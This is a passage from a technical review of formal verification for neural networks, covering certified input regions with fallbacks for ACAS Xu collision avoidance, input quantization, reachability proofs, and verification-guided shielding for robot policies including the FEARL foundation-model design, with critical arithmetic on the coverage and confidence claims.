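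Mining is not entirely circular, because Geng and colleagues group the training images by labels that people supplied. The test images provide another check, since none of the 8,865 images of other digits follows the proved pattern for 1. If the test images are independent draws from the same source as new digits, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of the new digits that follow the pattern are not 1s. This is good evidence of correctness on ordinary digits, but it comes from the labelled test set and would be just as strong without the proof.

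Geng and colleagues also show images that follow one digit's pattern but are labelled as another digit. They argue that many of these labels are wrong, and some do look wrong. But if developers set aside every image whose label conflicts with a pattern, no image can count as evidence against that pattern. People who have not seen the network's answer should decide which label is right.

Minimal patterns strengthen the objection, because each dropped requirement can extend the region towards the full set of inputs that the network labels 1. A pattern that selected exactly that set would satisfy the property automatically and would include every input that the network wrongly labels 1. High coverage is therefore informative only if few images of other digits follow the pattern, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* does not report how many do. Developers could count them with the existing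 test set.

The objection applies less to the method of Cheng and colleagues, because people choose the forbidden steering output and label the bends, and only the ranges come from the network. But the bend detector and the steering output depend on the same hidden values. If the main network treats a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, the detector may fail to report a right-hand bend while the steering output points left. The hidden values can still be within their usual ranges, so the monitor raises no alarm, and the proof holds because its condition, a reported right-hand bend, is not met. A detector with its own network would be less likely to make the same mistake, but a proof about the main network's hidden layer would then no longer connect the bend to the steering.

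## Certifying most of the input space, with a fallback for the rest

If a system has only a few numerical inputs, developers can try to certify the whole input space instead of selected regions. They divide the space into boxes, try to prove the property for each box, and record which proofs fail. At runtime, the system checks which box each new input falls in. It uses the network's output if that box is certified and a fallback otherwise.

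Suppose a classifier on the unit square changes its label where the horizontal coordinate is 0.5055. Developers divide the square into 100 by 100 boxes and try to prove that the label is constant in each. This boundary crosses only one column of boxes, so a good verifier certifies 9,900 boxes and leaves 100 to the fallback. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 would cut the fallback's share of the square from 1% to 0.1%, but would take 100 times as many proof attempts.

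Under this scheme every input has either a proof or a fallback, and the lookup tests exactly the condition that the proof assumed.

### Boxes checked against a lookup table

Aircraft collision avoidance suits the scheme unusually well, because a table already defines the right answers. The designers of ACAS Xu, the system for unmanned aircraft discussed earlier, filled the table with a score for each piece of advice in every situation on a grid, and the system gives the advice with the best score. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, reports that the table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight computer has 512 MB. Neural networks can imitate the table in far less space, but they sometimes give different advice.

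Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined the two. They used the table's grid values as the edges of boxes. For each box $l$, they compared the set of advice that the network can give anywhere in the box with the set that the table gives at its corners. The box passes if

$$\text{advice}_{\text{network}}(l) \subseteq \text{advice}_{\text{table}}(l).$$

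The design keeps table entries for the boxes that fail. In flight, it checks whether the current situation lies in one of those boxes, then uses the table if it does and the network otherwise.

In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one piece of advice, so the network must give that advice throughout the box. The test is more lenient in the other 13%. If some corners have "weak left" and others "clear of conflict", the network may give either answer anywhere in the box. Passing therefore guarantees that the network's advice matches a neighbouring table entry, but not necessarily the nearest one.

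An incomplete verifier went through all 304,000 boxes in about 15 minutes. Two complete verifiers then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it had left undecided. Christensen and colleagues report that the two best designs agreed with the table 95.4% and 95.8% of the time. These figures seem to describe table entries rather than boxes, since Damour and colleagues measured accuracy entry by entry. The share of boxes that failed was smaller than the 4.6% and 4.2% of entries that would then disagree. Published sizes for the stored part range from 4 kB to 162 kB, but at 24 bytes per box even the largest corresponds to only 6,750 boxes, or 2.2% of the total.

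The fallback probably acts more often in dangerous encounters than this share suggests. At ranges beyond 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advice is "clear of conflict", which is easy to learn. Within 5,000 feet, only 15% is, and the networks agreed with the table less often at short range. The boxes that the fast verifier failed on were also mostly those where the table's advice is to turn.

The 304,000 boxes cover only cases where both aircraft are at fixed speeds and already at the same altitude. Damour and colleagues put the number of boxes for all five inputs at 36.8 billion. At the rate of the fastest run, one machine would need more than 600 years to check them.

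### Checking grid points instead

Christensen and colleagues replace the proof with a much simpler test. They run each network at every grid point and store the table's advice wherever the network's advice differs. They train the networks on the same points, because the networks only need to memorise a finite table.

The study uses two simplified, open-source systems from Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. HCAS advises on turns and VCAS on climbing or descending. (A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte.)

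| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the fallback table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

For VCAS, an error rate of 2.2% leaves roughly 800,000 exceptions, which take up almost all of the memory.

Christensen and colleagues report savings of one to three orders of magnitude, but they compare these systems with the 4 GiB table for the full problem. Julian and Kochenderfer's tables for the simplified systems take 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, so the true savings are about eightfold and fivefold. Those tables also store a score for every possible piece of advice. Storing only the best advice at each grid point, at one byte per point, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the networks and exceptions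 together. The study also proposes a more compact format that would reduce VCAS to about 20 MiB. The networks are hardly necessary at this scale, and the study itself presents the result as a demonstration of the method.

### States between grid points

Testing a network at grid points does not establish what it does between them. The HCAS grid includes intruder distances of 5,000 and 7,000 feet, and a network could be right at both but wrong at 6,200.

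The system avoids this by moving every measured state to the nearest grid point before looking anything up. An intruder at 6,200 feet counts as one at 7,000, so the network receives only tested inputs. The original tables instead interpolate between the scores at neighbouring grid points.

Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, had already shown how rounding turns a finite test into a proof for every input. They place a rounding function $q$ in front of the network $f$, so that the system computes

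$$f^q(x) = f(q(x)), \qquad q(x) \in S,$$

where $S$ is the finite set of grid points. Suppose a requirement states that every input with property $P$ must produce an output with property $R$. Developers then only have to check that $f(s)$ has property $R$ for each $s$ in the set

$$S_P = \{\,q(x) : x \text{ has property } P\,\}.$$

One version of the collision-avoidance problem has five inputs and 860,672 grid points. A single processor core evaluated the larger of two networks at every point in 0.87 seconds, while a conventional verifier took 171 seconds to check one requirement for that network. Rounding inputs to grid points slowed the network by about 2%. The check runs the same program that the aircraft would use, which avoids the mismatch between exact arithmetic in proofs and rounded arithmetic in practice.

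Developers also have to test grid points just outside the region that a requirement describes. For one requirement, which applies to intruders at bearings from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, Jia and Rinard tested the 60 grid points within those limits. But bearings between −0.4 and about −0.393 round to a grid value of −0.471, so $S_P$ contains another 30 points, which would take no noticeable time to test.

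Rounding settles what the network will do, but the advice at the nearest grid point may be wrong for the actual state. Bearings on the HCAS grid are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. At 5,000 feet, that shift moves the intruder's assumed position about 390 feet sideways, and a near miss is usually defined as a horizontal separation below 500 feet. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which rounding to the nearest table entry still gave effective advice, but the proof does not cover how well the advice works.

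Developers would have enough time to test the full problem this way. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a realistic grid for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, which would take 20 minutes to test at Jia and Rinard's speed. Memory is the bigger obstacle. If 0.35% of the points were still wrong and each exception took 21 bytes to store, 40 networks would need 3.5 GB for exceptions alone, about seven times what the flight computer has.

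### Whether the advice prevents collisions

Agreement with a table is useful only if following the advice keeps aircraft apart. To check whether their networks' advice does this, Julian and Kochenderfer divided the possible encounters into cells and used a verifier to list all the advice the networks could give in each cell. They then worked out which cells the aircraft could reach one second later, and repeated this step until the set of reachable cells either included a near miss or stopped changing.

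For HCAS this took 14.8 billion verifier queries and 227 hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart if the pilot turns at exactly the assumed rate and the intruder flies straight. With slightly looser limits on turning, the calculation no longer ruled out a near miss. Networks retrained to warn more readily passed when turn rates differed from the assumed values by up to 0.2 degrees per second.

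The proof failed when measured positions could be wrong by 5%, because the networks might keep reversing their advice. It also failed in initial tests where both aircraft flew at the same speed, as they do in Christensen and colleagues' setup, which fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. The calculation overestimates the region the aircraft can reach, so these failures do not show that the systems are unsafe. But a system can match its table at every grid point without a proof that it avoids collisions.

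Another option is to certify starting situations rather than individual inputs. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) started each encounter when an aircraft first detects an intruder, at a distance of 8,000 feet. They divided the possible positions and headings into 198,764 cells and followed each encounter until the intruder was out of range again. After 12 days of computing, they had proved that 90.3% of the starting states could not lead to a collision. They suggest that a monitor could switch to a more robust controller for the rest.

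Coverage was only about 75% for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, and 85% to 100% elsewhere. If most real conflicts come from those two directions, coverage weighted by probability would be closer to 75% than to 90%. The proof also assumes that the intruder keeps a constant speed and heading. A monitor that checks only the starting state would miss an intruder that turns later.

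### Shielding a robot only where its policy may be unsafe

Developers rarely have a table of correct actions for a robot, but they can often list forbidden ones. A shield is a program that checks each action against that list and replaces any that are forbidden. It can serve as the fallback for a neural policy, the network that chooses a robot's next action.

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks, varying only the random seed. In the simpler task, Particle World, an agent moves around a simulated arena. Its eight inputs are the distances to the nearest obstacle in four directions, its own position and the target's position. The agent must never move towards an obstacle by more than the distance between them.

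The five best policies for this task reached the target in 91% to 97% of trials, and none collided in 100 trials. A complete verifier still found inputs for which each policy breaks the rule. These results are compatible because 100 trials without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below 3%. In a later comparison, the same policies had collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%.

A shield that checked every action prevented all collisions, but it made the system 31 to 40 times slower, although it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore looked for the inputs where the policy does not need it:

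1. Draw random inputs from a box, starting with the whole input space. If none of them leads to a forbidden action, mark the box as probably safe. Otherwise, either mark it as unsafe or split it and repeat the test on the parts.
2. Run a complete verifier on every box marked as probably safe. If it finds a counterexample, mark the box as unsafe.
3. Merge neighbouring unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones.
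4. While the robot is running, use the shield only when the input lies in one of the merged boxes.

Sampling alone took 4 to 8 minutes per policy in Particle World. The second step took about two hours, but it provides the proof. The third step, merging unsafe boxes, is necessary because the procedure left an average of about 60,000 of them, which take a long time to search. Merged boxes can include some safe inputs, so the shield runs more often than necessary, but this does not weaken the guarantee. Merging certified boxes would be unsound, because the gaps between them might contain unsafe inputs.

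In the second task, Mapless Navigation, a robot finds its way to a target using seven laser distance readings and the target's direction and distance. The table shows how often each system used the shield and how much slower it was than a system without a shield.

| Policies | Steps with the shield active | Slowdown, shield always on | Slowdown, selective shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, all five | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
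| Mapless Navigation, two of five | 53–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 3.5–3.6 times |
| Mapless Navigation, other three | 1–3% | 4.5–4.6 times | 1.5–1.8 times |

These shares come from running the policies, so they measure how likely an input is to be covered. In Particle World, 55% to 71% of the inputs the agent met were in certified boxes. The Mapless Navigation policies had the same design and similar training, yet the least covered policy needed the shield almost 50 times as often as the most covered one. Coverage of Le and Cao's digit networks also varied widely between training runs.

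For Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step to save time, so those boxes are based only on sampling. The rules for this task are also incomplete, because the laser readings are 30 degrees apart and both the policy and the shield can miss an obstacle between two of them.

### The cost of looking up an input

Searching a plain list of 60,000 boxes with eight inputs can take 960,000 comparisons, while the Particle World policy needs only 448 multiplications to choose an action. Without merging, the lookup could take more computation than everything else combined.

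The published slowdowns give a rough idea of how long the lookup takes after merging. For one Particle World policy, a permanent shield made the system 40 times slower, so the shield added 39 times the running time of the policy alone. Using it on 28.6% of steps should add about 11 times that running time, for a total slowdown of 12.2. The measured slowdown was 14.1. The lookup probably accounts for the difference of 1.9, which would mean it takes almost twice as long as running the unshielded system. For the Mapless Navigation policy that used the shield least, the same calculation gives a slowdown of 1.05, but the measured figure was 1.6, so nearly all of its remaining delay seems to come from the lookup. These estimates ignore differences in the length of the runs.

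A better data structure can make the lookup much faster. Christensen and colleagues store their exceptions in a k-d tree, which narrows the search by repeatedly dividing the space in two. Their systems take 20 to 57 microseconds per piece of advice, including running the network, and have one second available. The splitting procedure for robots also produces a tree, and if developers kept it, they could find the box for any input with one comparison per split. The monitor that checks a satellite controller's certificate during operation stores no boxes, but it has to complete a new check at every step.

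### A small safety module behind a foundation model

A robot that acts on camera images and written instructions has far too many possible inputs for this approach. In 2026 Corsi and colleagues proposed a workaround, FEARL, which splits the controller in two. The larger part is a foundation model, a general-purpose network trained on very broad data. It turns the image and instruction into a context, a list of 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. The smaller part, the safety module, has only two layers of 32 neurons. It chooses the action based on the context and the readings $s$ from a few safety sensors.

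The rules refer only to the sensors. If a rule forbids certain actions whenever the readings are in a region $R$, the safety module has to satisfy

$$\text{for every } s \in R \text{ and every context } z: \quad \text{action}(s, z) \text{ is not forbidden.}$$

Because this must hold for every possible context, the certificate does not depend on whether the foundation model interprets the image correctly. It covers a photograph unlike anything in the training data as well as a familiar one, provided that the sensor readings and context lie in the certified region.

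Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL on simulated tasks. One version of the indoor task uses SmolVLA, an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Safety sensor inputs | Certified volume | Actions replaced | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 2 | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor, custom model | 11 | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
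| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor | 3 | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Without the shield, the policies broke a rule or collided in up to 2.7% of episodes, and with it they never did. The shield lowered success rates only slightly, except for SmolVLA's, which fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only about one action in 90. An episode can last 500 steps, so the shield may replace up to five or six actions per episode, and it does not account for the goal when selecting the replacements.

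The paper explains the small losses with a theorem that bounds the loss in total reward by the product of the number of steps, the peak density of visits, the uncertified volume and the maximum reward. The peak density is at least 1, so the bound for SmolVLA is at least $500 \times 0.088 = 44$ times the maximum reward, which is too large to rule out any loss. The bounds for the other tasks also exceed the maximum reward, so the evidence that shielding loses little reward is experimental.

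Certified volume can also include situations in which no action is forbidden. In the outdoor task, the rules apply only when the robot is near the edge of the workspace and facing certain directions, which is 25% of all combinations of position and heading. If the 82.7% refers to the whole input space, as little as 31% of the part where a rule applies could be certified.

FEARL's results don't include the share of steps that fell outside the certified region. The share of actions replaced is lower than that figure, because the shield doesn't replace safe actions even outside the region. Coverage by probability is therefore unknown for these tasks, although the researchers could easily have recorded it.

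They also ran a version of the indoor policy on a real wheeled robot in a space of 2.5 by 1.8 metres. This version's certified volume was 77.1%. In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of episodes, or 5 out of 18. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall in the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time. Still, 18 shielded episodes without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

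The shield intervened in 7.8% of the real robot's steps, compared with at most 1.13% in the simulations. Corsi and colleagues call this consistent with an uncertified volume of 22.9%, but almost any rate would be, because a policy could spend nearly all of its time in the uncertified part of the input space or none of it.

### A certified region that rests on sampling

FEARL uses only the sampling step of the 2024 method, without the complete verifier, so its "certified" region is not certified in the strict sense. The simulation settings allow up to 0.5% of the region's volume to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence that the unsafe share is no higher.

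The reasoning behind such a guarantee is simple. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the chance that 3,500 independent random samples all miss the unsafe part is below

$$(1 - 0.005)^{3500} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{-8}.$$

Even after several thousand boxes, the chance of having accepted such a box is only about one in ten thousand. For the real robot, the researchers used 100 samples but kept the 0.5% limit, and reported 97.6% confidence. By the same calculation, 100 samples would miss an unsafe share of 0.5% with a probability of 61%. Unless the verifier uses more information than the samples, 100 samples would support 97.6% confidence only for a limit of about 3.7%.

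The shield does not check actions in this region, although up to 0.5% of it may be unsafe. If the robot's visits were spread evenly over the input space in the indoor task with the custom model, the guarantee would allow unsafe actions in $0.005 \times 0.789$, or about 0.4%, of steps, which is two in a full episode of 500 steps. The limit is looser if the robot often returns to the same situations, by the inequality that links volume to probability. The absence of violations in the tests is much better evidence of safety than the guarantee.

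Developers could remove the 0.5% by restoring the complete verifier. In Particle World, the verifier took about two hours on a network with eight inputs and two layers of 16 neurons. It could take much longer on FEARL's safety modules, which are larger and have between 23 and 131 inputs, most of them from the context.

### Where the scheme can work

The scheme depends on having few inputs to split. Even if each MNIST pixel could only be black or white, the grid would have $2^{784}$ points. FEARL can handle more than 100 inputs because it does not split them all. With a limit of 20 successive splits, it produces at most about a million boxes, each bounded along no more than 20 inputs. This works if the safety module's choice depends mainly on a few readings. If the choice depended on a complicated combination of context values, large parts of the space would remain uncertified.

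Developers must also be able to write down the property they want to certify. A collision-avoidance table specifies the right answer in every listed situation, but few systems have anything like it. Distance rules for robots are a reasonable substitute where the only danger is hitting something. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. Applying that rule requires recognising the glass in an image, which FEARL's safety sensors cannot do. If a foundation model did it instead, the guarantee would again depend on a network that nobody can verify.

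The fallback has to be safe wherever the system uses it. A shield can help only if at least one safe action is still available and its rules describe the robot's movements correctly. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer) proposes reusing results from control theory to prove neural controllers safe without a time limit, which could provide a firmer basis for such rules. If a fallback is safe everywhere, developers need a reason not to use it all the time. For aircraft the reason is the memory it needs, and for robots it is the computing time it needs or its lower success at the task.

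Both the lookup and the fallback rely on sensor readings, which can misrepresent the surroundings. In the trial with the real robot, the software recorded the maximum distance of 3 metres whenever a laser beam produced no valid reading. Shiny surfaces can cause such gaps, so the robot could be right in front of an obstacle while its input describes open space. The input would then lie in the certified region, the rules would forbid nothing, and the shield would let the robot drive on. Treating a missing reading as an obstacle would be safer, but the robot would stop more often for no reason.
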